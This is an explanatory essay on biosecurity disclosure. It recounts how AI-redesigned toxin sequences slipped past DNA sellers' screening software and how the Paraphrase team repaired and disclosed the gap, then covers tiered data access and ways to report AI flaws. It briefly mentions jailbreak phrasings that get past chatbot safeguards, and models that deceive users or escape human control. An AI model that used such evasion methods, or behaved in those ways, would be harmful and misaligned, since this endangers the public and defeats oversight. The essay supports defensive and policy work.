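Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was helping to organise a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete problem for the participants. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann, who works on protein engineering, whether someone could use freely available design tools to get a known toxin past DNA sellers' checks. They chose ricin and worked entirely on computers. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates their internal report to 27 October 2023.

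Horvitz approached the heads of two large DNA sellers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Twist's chief executive referred him to James Diggans, who ran the company's biosecurity programme. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the two companies tested thousands of redesigned versions of ricin, and up to 100% passed undetected. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions on his own program, which caught almost none. He told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that his heart froze (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025). The newspaper says four sellers took part in the first test, but Microsoft names only two.

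The two researchers also showed their paper to a few trusted people, some of them in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's biosecurity lead, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz he probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz had written it to start a discussion among experts, and now had to decide which experts could see it.

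He consulted Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, and Bell's staff about how they handle zero days. Their advice steered the project towards the model of a computer emergency response team, like the one DARPA funded after the Morris program. Biology apparently had no standing team of this kind for Horvitz and Wittmann to call, so they assembled one. It included Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, RTX BBN, two other companies or research organisations that work on screening, the University of Birmingham and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

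Beal asked the others whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew nearly enough to be included. This rule is a reasonable way to estimate how much a person would gain from hearing the secret, but a skilled person won't necessarily keep it. A team using the rule should also ask whether the person can help with the repair.

Wittmann recalls in Microsoft's podcast on the project that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But that patch dealt with ricin, and the team could not assume it would work for other toxins. Diggans and Beal therefore listed 62 toxins, mostly ones already under export controls, and 10 viral proteins. Microsoft produced redesigned versions of all 72, which the toolmakers used to test and improve their programs. Horvitz recalls that in about July 2024 the team told IGSC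 members about the weakness, how to fix it and where to get the updated software.

| Task | With an ordinary software flaw | In the Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the flaw exists | Show a working attack on a test computer | Show that screening misses redesigned sequences, without making any toxin |
| Find someone to repair it | Contact the product's maker | Contact two sellers' leaders, then bring in several toolmakers |
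| Test the repair | Try the attack again | Try many redesigned versions of 72 proteins |
| Distribute the repair | Send users an update | Update the screening programs, then tell sellers through their consortium |
| Publish | Often after about 90 days | After about two years, with some data under tiered access |

The team waited because the design tools were free to download. If it had announced the weakness in October 2023, an attacker could have tried to exploit it before sellers had a defence. The delay also left sellers outside the group relying on weak software for months without knowing it. But when the consortium's members heard about the problem, they could install a fix at once. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says the confidential work on methods and fixes took ten months.

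Deciding what to publish, and how, took far longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years according to Wittmann. The team released a cautious preprint in December 2024. Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for other researchers to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Experts the team consulted disagreed, some urging full disclosure and others much more secrecy. Wittmann hopes that other teams can decide faster now that they have an example to follow.

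### How far the "zero day" comparison goes

In computing, "zero day" means that defenders have had zero days to prepare. The term partly fits the Paraphrase Project, because sellers did not know about the weakness and outsiders could have found it. The label probably also helped Microsoft's security staff see at once what sort of problem Horvitz had and which procedures might apply.

Microsoft admits that the analogy isn't perfect, because the team was looking for weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Software companies often learn of a zero day when criminals are already exploiting it. In *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Diggans says that Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. If he is right,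 waiting ten months to publicize the weakness was much less risky than it would have been for a flaw in a web browser. But Twist could refer only the orders it noticed, so the figure is weaker evidence about orders designed to escape notice.

Nor is the damage immediate, since someone who gets a DNA order past the screening still has the laboratory work ahead of him.

The word "patch" can mislead too, because a programmer can often remove a faulty line of code for good, whereas Diggans says that the toolmakers had no fixed set of sequences to search for. The weakness is therefore a class in Sinha and colleagues' sense, and toolmakers can block many instances of it while a better design tool could still exploit it. Beal and Horvitz came to think that screening software needs constant updates, which Horvitz imagined arriving in the background, as Windows updates do.

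### What the repairs achieved

For the published study, the team tested four screening programs on redesigned versions of the 72 proteins. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025) gives the total number of versions as 76,080. The programs caught nearly all the proteins in their natural form. On the redesigned versions, two programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most through, according to an article that Schneier quotes. The makers of three of the programs then updated them.

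After the updates, the programs missed about 3% of versions, but accounts of the study differ on which versions this percentage covers. *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, in Science News, refers to 3% of variants, and the engineers' institute refers to 3% of potentially dangerous sequences. The abstract of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the improvement for versions more likely to work like the original, so the 3% almost certainly refers to that group and not to all 76,080. The programs generally ignored the others, many of which would probably do nothing, and a seller would not want to delay orders for harmless DNA.

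An attacker could not easily exploit the remaining 3%. They would need a version that both evades the software and works, without knowing beforehand which versions do either, and each failed order could draw attention. Still, 3% is an average over known test cases. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University who praised the project, asked what vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

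He also pointed out that the team had not made any of the proteins. Every statement about which versions were dangerous relied on a computer prediction of their shape. Casadevall thought laboratory work would be an important check, though treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided this problem by testing harmless proteins in place of toxins. Redesigned proteins with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their activity. The design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening, and checking the results took considerable time, skill and money. The immediate danger was therefore probably smaller than the original alarm suggested. However, another version of the abstract restricts this conclusion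 to common tools from early 2024, when the study began. Horvitz, Wittmann and Diggans all took part in the study, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.

In July 2026 the original team, with one new member, reported another, harder computer-based test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four programs still worked without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The team concluded that the updated programs work against widely used design tools but would fail if those tools improved enough. The test cases came from the original project, so the results are weak evidence about newer design tools. Diggans would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

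Schneier doubts that defenders can keep up, because he expects AI to improve faster at creating something deadly than at detecting the parts. By contrast, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026), which presents a rival screening system, predicts that screening may for many years prevent widespread access to the agents most likely to cause a pandemic, although advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective.

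Much depends on whether software can learn to judge what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. Feldman and colleagues, who want to check the scientist placing the order, think reliable prediction is out of reach. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that a working protein has to satisfy physical and chemical constraints that a model could learn, and proposes starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Both views may be right for now, since no such software is ready for sellers to use. Until it is, a program that performs well against traditional threats may do worse against heavily redesigned ones, and sellers have to decide which kind of threat matters more.

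### Orders that nobody checks

Even perfect screening software would catch dangerous orders only at the sellers that use it. Screening is voluntary, which is why some people want governments to require it. Some laboratories can also bypass sellers by making DNA on their own benchtop machines. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that full coverage may be unnecessary if attackers cannot tell which sellers screen.

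Sellers that screen orders can also make mistakes. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) describes an earlier test, carried out with the FBI's knowledge, in which most sellers shipped DNA that should have worried them. Some of those sellers belonged to the IGSC, and the consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. Khan and Thorat, biologists in Bengaluru who had no part in either test, complain that voluntary bodies cannot enforce their standards and that attempts to defeat biological safeguards in order to improve them are still rare.

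Their criticism applies to the Paraphrase Project too. The team tested software, but a real order also passes through a salesperson, a customer check and perhaps a human reviewer. A fuller red-team exercise would test the whole process, under rules that kept any dangerous DNA from leaving the building.

### Why it worked, and where else it might

The team had to reach only a few organisations. Four screening programs were enough for the main study, and the sellers already had a consortium that could pass on the result. Manufacture of complex genes is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. If the flaw had been in how thousands of university laboratories store their samples, the team would have had to contact each laboratory separately.

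The leaders of those organisations wanted to help. Diggans says his first reaction was gratitude and excitement. Companies don't always welcome reports of flaws in their products, and Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS mentions security researchers who describe being mistreated when they tried to report flaws in pacemakers. DNA sellers depend on public trust, and Microsoft's chief scientist approached them privately and offered to help with a fix. He could get a chief executive's attention and already had contacts at the White House, whereas a doctoral student with the same discovery might have waited weeks for a reply.

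Microsoft was a good convenor because its security staff had dealt with zero-day vulnerabilities before and it didn't compete with the companies that had to cooperate. The repair needed only software changes, not changes to people's bodies, equipment or public habits. Few people seem to be trying to misuse synthetic DNA, so the team had time to test its work.

Some other risks meet several of these conditions. The judgements in the table are rough, and a particular case could easily differ.

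| Risk | Can a few organisations fix it? | Is the fix in software? | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way round the biological safeguards of chatbots that companies run themselves | Yes | Usually, though a new method may appear | Good, if rival companies will share the warning |
| A flaw in programs that laboratories use to read DNA | Often | Yes | Good, but every laboratory has to install the update |
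| A benchtop DNA machine that does not screen | Its maker can, for new machines | Partly | Moderate, since old machines may never connect to the internet |
| A dangerous ability in an open-weight biological design tool | No, because anyone may hold a copy | No | Poor for the tool itself |
| A newly discovered way to make a virus more dangerous | No | No | Very poor |

The chatbot case is the most promising, and Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos to selected defenders had some of the same features. The weakest point in the chatbot case may be the convenor, because AI companies compete fiercely and one that learns of a rival's flaw could gain from publicising it.

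The poor fit of open-weight tools needs qualifying, because the Paraphrase Project began with that problem. Microsoft could not recall the free design tools or control how people used them. The team instead strengthened a later step, where a small number of companies still had to turn a design into DNA. Wittmann argues for this approach in general, because a tool that can design useful proteins can also design harmful ones. A group facing a weakness with no owner can list the steps an attacker would still have to take, as in a joint assessment, and look for one that a few cooperative organisations control.

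## Publishing sensitive results and protecting sensitive data

After the toolmakers fixed their software, the Paraphrase team's paper could still help someone evade any program that hadn't been updated. A team with such a result can publish everything, delay publication, leave out details, share the details only with people it has vetted, or keep the result secret. It can also combine these options, and the Paraphrase team tried most of them within two years.

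### What each choice offers

| Choice | When it makes sense | What other scientists can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The result adds little to what an attacker could already find, or defenders everywhere need it at once | Everything |
| Delay | Someone is working on a repair and expects to finish it | Everything, but later |
| Remove detail | People need a warning but not the method | The reasoning, but not the result |
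| Release to vetted people | Defenders and other researchers need details that would also help an attacker | Everything, if they qualify |
| Withhold | The result would help an attacker a great deal and nobody could defend against it | Nothing |

Most biological research can be published in full without much worry. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that openness should be the default and controlled access an exception for very specific needs. If a project's likely harms greatly outweigh its benefits, he would rather researchers notice before they start than argue about it at publication. He also pointed out that many people who build biological AI tools don't care about journals and just post their work online, so journal policies won't affect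 them.

A temporary delay in publication does little harm to science. But a delay with no set date or condition for ending it can turn into permanent secrecy, because somebody can always find a reason to extend it.

Leaving out details gets a warning to people sooner, but peer reviewers can't vouch for a method they haven't seen. The Paraphrase team withheld some details from its manuscript and explained why, but the reviewers still asked for them. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent replication by the wrong people.

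A vague warning may also fail to persuade. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, the non-profit that joined the project, said on Microsoft Research's podcast that protein designers had read several papers on the dangers of AI in biology with hardly any data in them. They found the Paraphrase results much more convincing because the team showed its evidence.

Withholding a result avoids these arguments, but it also prevents anyone else from finding mistakes in it and defenders from preparing. Withholding makes sense when preparation would be hopeless, which is probably rare.

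The team eventually judged each piece of its material separately, asking what harm someone could do with it and whether publication would make that any easier for a person who already had the free design tools. Alexanian says this comparison let the team publish more. The October 2025 paper contains a lot of information that the December 2024 preprint left out.

### Why the most cautious reviewer tends to win

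At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said that the experts the team consulted before publishing had disagreed about the danger because their views tended to follow their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious experts could have an outsized influence, because the usual way to settle a disagreement was to remove information until every reviewer was satisfied.

If each of five reviewers independently has a one in five chance of objecting to a detail, and a single objection is enough to remove it, the detail is published about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With ten reviewers it is published about 11% of the time, so a team that consults more widely to be fair will publish less. This is the reverse of BlueDot's example, in which the least cautious of 25 people decides for everyone.

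A majority vote among the five would keep the detail about 94% of the time. That isn't obviously better, because the one person who objects may be the only one who understands how an attacker could use the detail.

Diggans wants the field to agree on categories of information hazard, with a shared vocabulary and a structured way to defend a classification, so that people "don't talk past each other". At the moment, a reviewer can say only that a detail makes her uncomfortable, which nobody can refute. With agreed categories, she would have to say what kind of hazard it presents and why, and others could respond. Twist began with a standard framework for rating software vulnerabilities, which helped but did not cover the particular risks of biological design tools.

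Categories won't settle every case. As Diggans acknowledged, nobody could test the experts' opinions without making the proteins.

Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, had an easier time with the experts who reviewed its protein models. It asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, and they reached agreement fairly readily. The instruction probably helped, but it also excluded the risks that experts disagree about most.

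### How IBBIS controls access

To meet *Science*'s demand for detail, the Paraphrase team gave its sensitive files to IBBIS, which releases them under tiered access. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse this kind of arrangement for handling an information hazard.

Alexanian describes three levels of material, from least to most sensitive. The first is the redesigned protein sequences, which would save an attacker the trouble of setting up the design tools. The second level adds a record of which sequences the screening programs caught. The third is the code that produced the sequences.

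Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the files for. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews each request, much as DNA sellers check customers. Alexanian says the aim was to define the grounds for refusal, with most applicants expected to pass. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why. If the committee refuses a request, it has to list its reasons, and the applicant can reply if they disagree.

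Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material and promise not to disclose it. The terms vary with what they receive. The agreement gives IBBIS grounds to act against someone who leaks the files, but it can't get the files back, so the committee's initial decision about whom to approve matters more than the contract.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration in perpetuity, modelled on one meant to fund a Stanford study of AI for as long as the university exists. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk has passed. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. Most research data have no such plan, though money alone can't guarantee that a competent successor will want the job.

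Alexanian, though, is IBBIS's technical lead and also co-wrote the paper. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong therefore has to ask for the evidence from an organisation that helped to write it and that Microsoft paid to look after the files. Written reasons for a refusal give some protection. An appeal to somebody outside IBBIS would be better, but Microsoft doesn't mention one in its account of the system.

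There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long the process takes, so outsiders can't tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped. Wittmann and colleagues also used this route for their follow-up test, published in July 2026. They withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed requests to IBBIS. Alexanian said in 2025 that she was talking to other holders of sensitive data about similar arrangements.

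### Levels for the data that train biological models

IBBIS protects the files of a few known projects. Biological design tools, however, learn from databases that laboratories around the world keep adding to, and the tools' abilities depend partly on what those databases contain. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controls for a narrow part of this data. It would sort the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so a BDL-3 dataset need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

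| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is nearly all biology | Anyone | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users under managed access | Logs of access and purpose, alerts for odd behaviour, download limits, risk scores |
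| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | The above, plus physical security keys, alerts shared between institutions and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | The above, plus a closed computing environment, decoy records and checks on how a user types |
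| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and a record of where all data came from |

Many of these controls are ordinary computer security. Odd behaviour might be a large download in the week before someone leaves her job, or a login from an unexpected country. A decoy is a false record that no legitimate project should need, so anyone who opens it attracts attention. It has to contain a subtle biological impossibility, and whoever plants it must make sure that no honest researcher builds a study on it.

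Other controls need more work. A watermark hidden in a sequence could show who leaked it, but the watermark may not survive editing or laboratory work, and someone could plant a false one to frame a colleague. Engineers also don't know how to let researchers use data without seeing it, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this may be impossible.

The closed environment is probably the most useful control on the list. A researcher sends her program to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already lets scientists study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the operators would also stop users from taking out trained models, which could carry much of what they learned from the data. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for very large AI training runs, which need far more computing power than a typical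 health study.

Some evidence suggests that restricting training data limits what models can do. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left many viral sequences out of the training data, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Several of the people behind the BDL proposal then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting unfamiliar sequences from such viruses and at recognising coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

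That experiment also shows the limits of the proposal, which covers only newly created data. The sequences were available, and anyone with the skill can use them to undo a developer's precautions. Bloomfield and colleagues put more weight on measurements of what a virus does, such as how well a variant resists antibodies, because they expect sequences alone to predict its behaviour poorly. They admit that some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If future models can learn most of what matters from sequences, the levels will need revision.

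### Objections from open science

Controlled access tends to favour scientists at rich, well-known institutions. For example, COGR, an association of American research institutions, explains that since January 2025 anyone who wants certain human genetic data on individual study participants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had to attest that their institution's computers meet a federal security standard. A large university has staff who can attest to this, but a small laboratory abroad may not. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers its models to vetted "organizations", which presumably makes access difficult for a researcher working alone.

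Supporters of controls take this objection seriously. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, makes equitable access one of its two principles; the other is matching controls to a tool's risk.

Paying for managed access is the harder part. Jaime Yassif, who works there, told the National Academies workshop that such systems will be expensive and that academics and start-ups can't afford them without government money. She wrote in early 2026 that she and her colleagues would next define the risk tiers and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared computing environment and let usage fees cover its running costs, but the fees could exclude the same poorly funded laboratories.

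Restrictions could also slow defence. Sofroniew acknowledged that removing viral data from ESM3 made it less useful to vaccine developers. Data committees can be slow too, and scientists who ask the NIH for human genetic data have waited months and complained of arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose fixed deadlines, appeals to an independent body, and an exemption for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

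The exemption only partly addresses the objection. Researchers prepare for outbreaks years in advance, and the first weeks of a new one, when data could help most, may pass before anyone declares it significant. Deadlines would probably help defenders more, provided the committees have enough staff to meet them.

Critics can also object that the dangerous data are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that they would control only data that laboratories produce from now on. This is a good answer for new measurements of how dangerous variants behave, which are expensive to make and still scarce, but a weak one for BDL-1, since another few thousand viral sequences add little to the very many already online. A government that adopted the scheme could reasonably leave BDL-1 data open and start by controlling the highest level.

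Data also cross borders easily, so the controls would achieve little if other countries with major laboratories published the same measurements freely.

Controls on data might lead to more openness elsewhere. If an attacker couldn't get the data needed to retrain a model for harm, its developer would have less reason to keep the model closed. Judd (2026) makes a similar case for US federal biological data. In Judd's view, coordinated access controls are necessary for the first time because AI models can combine data from many repositories, but those controls also make it safe to open the data.

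### An application from start to decision

Suppose a vaccine researcher at a small public institute in Paraguay applies to a committee for access to a BDL-3 dataset. The dataset, the committee and its rules are invented, but they follow Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal. The data show how 4,000 variants of a virus that farm workers occasionally catch respond to antibodies, and how easily each variant spreads between animals. She wants to train a model to identify which of six candidate vaccines protects against the most variants. She asks to publish the finished model, and to download the whole dataset because her internet connection is unreliable.

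The committee has 30 days. It confirms her identity and calls the institute's director, who vouches for the project. One member still wants to refuse, because he has never heard of the institute. The chair asks him what harm he expects and how a more famous employer would prevent it. He can't answer, and withdraws the objection.

The security engineer worries more specifically that nobody at the institute monitors its server, so neither the institute nor the committee would know if someone copied the files. She proposes that the researcher work in the closed environment instead. This also deals with the poor connection, because the researcher only has to send a small program, which can keep running if the line fails.

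The virologist notices that the project doesn't need the measurements of spread, and the committee removes them. The committee spends the most time discussing the finished model. The machine-learning engineer points out that a model which recognises variants that escape a vaccine could help someone look for new ones. The virologist replies that no health ministry will trust the work unless other scientists can check it. They agree to keep the model in the closed environment and let the journal's reviewers apply for temporary accounts to test it there.

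On the 24th day, the committee approves the project for a year. The researcher may export the ranking of the six vaccines and the model's accuracy figures after a staff member has checked them. She may not download the data, export the model or share her account. In its letter, the committee gives a reason for each restriction and tells her where to appeal.

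## Reporting flaws and pooling warning signs

The vaccine researcher in Paraguay knew where to send her application and how long the committee had to answer. People who come across a danger by accident often don't know where to report it or how long the recipient has to respond. A tester who gets past a chatbot's safeguards, an engineer whose new model turns out to be surprisingly good at virology and a salesperson who distrusts a customer need to report to different people, and some have much less time than others.

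### Three kinds of message

| Message | Example | Who needs it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a model or tool | A way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards of several chatbots | Everyone who can repair an affected product, and later its users | Owners within days, the public after a repair or an agreed delay |
| A newly found dangerous capability | A model under test that is far better at designing virus variants than its predecessor | The developer's managers, and the agencies and companies that could prepare a defence | Before release if possible |
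| A sign that a particular user intends harm | A customer who invents an employer and asks how to avoid a DNA seller's checks | Companies the customer may try next, and the authorities if the sign is strong | Hours or days, before an order ships |

The three kinds of message also differ in what they should contain. The person repairing a flaw needs enough detail to reproduce it but doesn't need information about any user. An agency can start preparing for a new capability without knowing how to make the model display it. A warning about a user contains personal data about somebody who is probably innocent, so it should go to as few people as possible. If a company collects all three in one inbox, an urgent message may wait behind dozens of complaints about rude chatbot replies.

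The deadline for sharing a warning about a capability depends on the field. SecureBio points out that a biological attacker still has laboratory work to do, so biological defenders usually have more time before an attack than cyber defenders, but they also need longer to prepare. Warnings about a user are more urgent. A DNA order can reach the customer within days, so the seller can do little with a warning that comes a month later.

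### Reporting a dangerous capability

In 2024 a group of AI policy researchers proposed a system for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, loosely modelled on how software researchers disclose flaws. It would cover models that make it much easier to produce weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyber attacks or escape human control.

The system has three roles. Finders discover the capability. They may work for the AI developer or be independent researchers, so developers would have to publish a policy for accepting outside reports. A coordinator inside the US government receives the reports, which may be voluntary or required by law, and passes the important ones to defenders, who investigate and respond. Defenders would include working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency, as well as AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power. A computing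 firm, for instance, could tighten its security and keep records of who had used its machines.

Two imagined cases show how this might work. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computers, and the government and AI developers use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, somebody improves a free biological design tool so much that it helps with designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so governments track what such tools can do and gradually develop countermeasures. The coordinator gives defenders a head start in both cases, but they can hope to finish before attackers begin only in the first.

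Many of the experts consulted for the proposal complained that "dangerous capability" is too vague a term. A company that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that can't tell whether a report would have legal protection may report nothing. The proposal therefore calls for a standards body or similar organisation to develop a common language for ranking reports by urgency. It also notes that no agency is clearly responsible for some newer risks, such as models that deceive their users.

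The plan was meant to build on a reporting requirement in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A coordinator in Washington would also have little control over a design tool developed elsewhere. RAND (2026) warns that several safeguards become less effective if the United States acts alone, and describes existing safeguards as scattered across companies, governments and countries.

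The government also has to share information with the companies. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), developers need biological threat information from the government to design meaningful safeguards, while agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. A developer that doesn't know what real attackers have tried will probably test only for the attacks its own staff can imagine.

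### Reporting a flaw

People who find a flaw in an AI product often have trouble working out which form to fill in. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some people posted their jailbreaks on social media instead.

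Flaws that affect several companies' models take the most work to report. Companies don't normally pass reports on to their rivals, so the finder has to submit a separate one to each company, on a different form and under different rules about publication. The Paraphrase team had a similar problem with DNA screening software, but it had a chief scientist at Microsoft to contact those affected.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the people who receive the reports wanted detail. To repair a flaw, a developer may need to know the model, the version, the country and whether the user reached the model through the company's website or somebody else's product. Most existing forms either have a field only for the model's name or provide a blank box for the other details.

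FLARE-AI, the system they designed, is meant to satisfy both groups. The reporter first answers a few questions to classify the problem, then sees only the fields that matter for that kind of report. Six fields are compulsory. The system produces a standard file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it herself, or let the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon helped to develop FLARE-AI, and an early demonstration is online.

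Its definitions are useful to a mixed team. An "incident" has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Safety engineers call a condition that could lead to an incident a "hazard", while security engineers call it a "vulnerability". "Flaw" covers all of these, so a biologist and a programmer can file the same report without first agreeing on terminology.

Sending one report to many recipients suits a jailbreak better than a biological finding, because some of the possible recipients publish what they receive and the 32 organisations included no specialist biosecurity body. A researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous advice about a pathogen should probably download the file, remove the model's answer and choose the recipient herself. The form already has guidance for images of child sexual abuse, because a reporter who attaches one as evidence may be breaking the law. It could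 include similar guidance for hazardous biological details.

### Who exchanges warnings now

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies founded in 2023, is the closest thing they have to a permanent information exchange. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Biotechnology has had its own information sharing and analysis centre, BIO-ISAC, since 2021. That November, it warned companies about malicious software at two biomanufacturing sites, the first of which had been attacked in the spring. BIO-ISAC deals mainly with attacks on biology companies' computers rather than with identifying customers who want to make weapons.

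An ISAC for AI has been slower to appear. The US government's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as a proposal. The paper describes the Forum as a partial solution because it includes only some of the leading companies and lacks structured, day-to-day sharing of security information.

Gekker and colleagues also tried to estimate the value of better sharing relative to other projects. They listed 60 ideas, partly from five interviews, and 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added more at a workshop. These experts then rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counted ten times as much as the next. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted existing work on each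 project. They calculated cost-effectiveness as importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A body for sharing information, such as an AI ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended rules for reporting security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The published ranking combines government intelligence, reporting rules and an AI ISAC into "information and incident sharing", which ranks second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The importance rank comes from government intelligence and the cost-effectiveness rank from the reporting rules. An AI ISAC on its own ranked seventh in importance, and the reporting rules scored about seven times higher than the ISAC on cost-effectiveness. This suggests writing the rules before setting up an ISAC, although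 an ISAC could enforce rules that companies might otherwise ignore.

The exact order means little, because only 8.4 points separate first place from sixth. If one of the 14 experts changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by about 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14). The participants specialised in AI, cybersecurity and national security, so the ranking is also a poor guide to the value of warnings shared between AI companies and DNA sellers.

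### Weak signs that add up

An AI company may notice a user asking odd questions about a virus, while a DNA seller receives a slightly strange order and a supplier of laboratory materials gets a new customer who gives a home address. Each company has plenty of innocent customers like this. RAND argues that signs that seem harmless separately can form a clear warning when combined. Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the argument describes an attacker who tries several models, approaches several DNA sellers and buys materials from separate vendors.

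An example with invented numbers shows how much pooling alarms could help. Suppose that 10 million people use all three companies and one in a million is planning an attack, so there are ten attackers. Each company has an alarm that goes off for half of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. An attacker is therefore 50 times as likely as an innocent customer to set off a given alarm. If the alarms are independent, each one that goes off multiplies the odds that the customer is an attacker by 50.

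| Invented figures: customers who set off | Attackers | Innocent customers | Chance that one of them is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company's alarm | 5 | 100,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| The AI company's and the DNA seller's | 2.5 | 1,000 | About 1 in 400 |
| All three | 1.25 | 10 | About 1 in 9 |

Someone could telephone 11 people, whereas no company could investigate 100,000. A customer who sets off three alarms is still probably innocent, so the result justifies a few questions and perhaps a delayed order, but not an accusation.

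Waiting for all three alarms also means missing nearly nine of the ten attackers. If the companies investigated anyone who set off at least two, they would catch five attackers on average but would have to check about 3,000 innocent people.

The alarms are probably not independent. A virologist who asks a chatbot about a virus is much more likely than other people to order viral DNA, and she also buys laboratory materials. If 20% of the innocent customers who set off the first alarm also set off the second, and half of those set off the third, then 10,000 innocent people set off all three alarms instead of ten. The chance that one of the people flagged is an attacker falls from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 8,000. The third alarm adds nothing because a virologist is just as likely as an attacker to set it off. If all three companies copied the same watch list, three alarms would be no more informative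 than one, and the chance would go back to 1 in 20,000.

If each independent alarm went off for 2% of innocent customers instead of 1%, all three would go off for 80 innocent people instead of ten, and the chance that someone who set off all three was an attacker would drop to about 1 in 65. Nobody knows the true share of attackers. If it were one in ten million, that chance would be about 1 in 80 at the original alarm rates.

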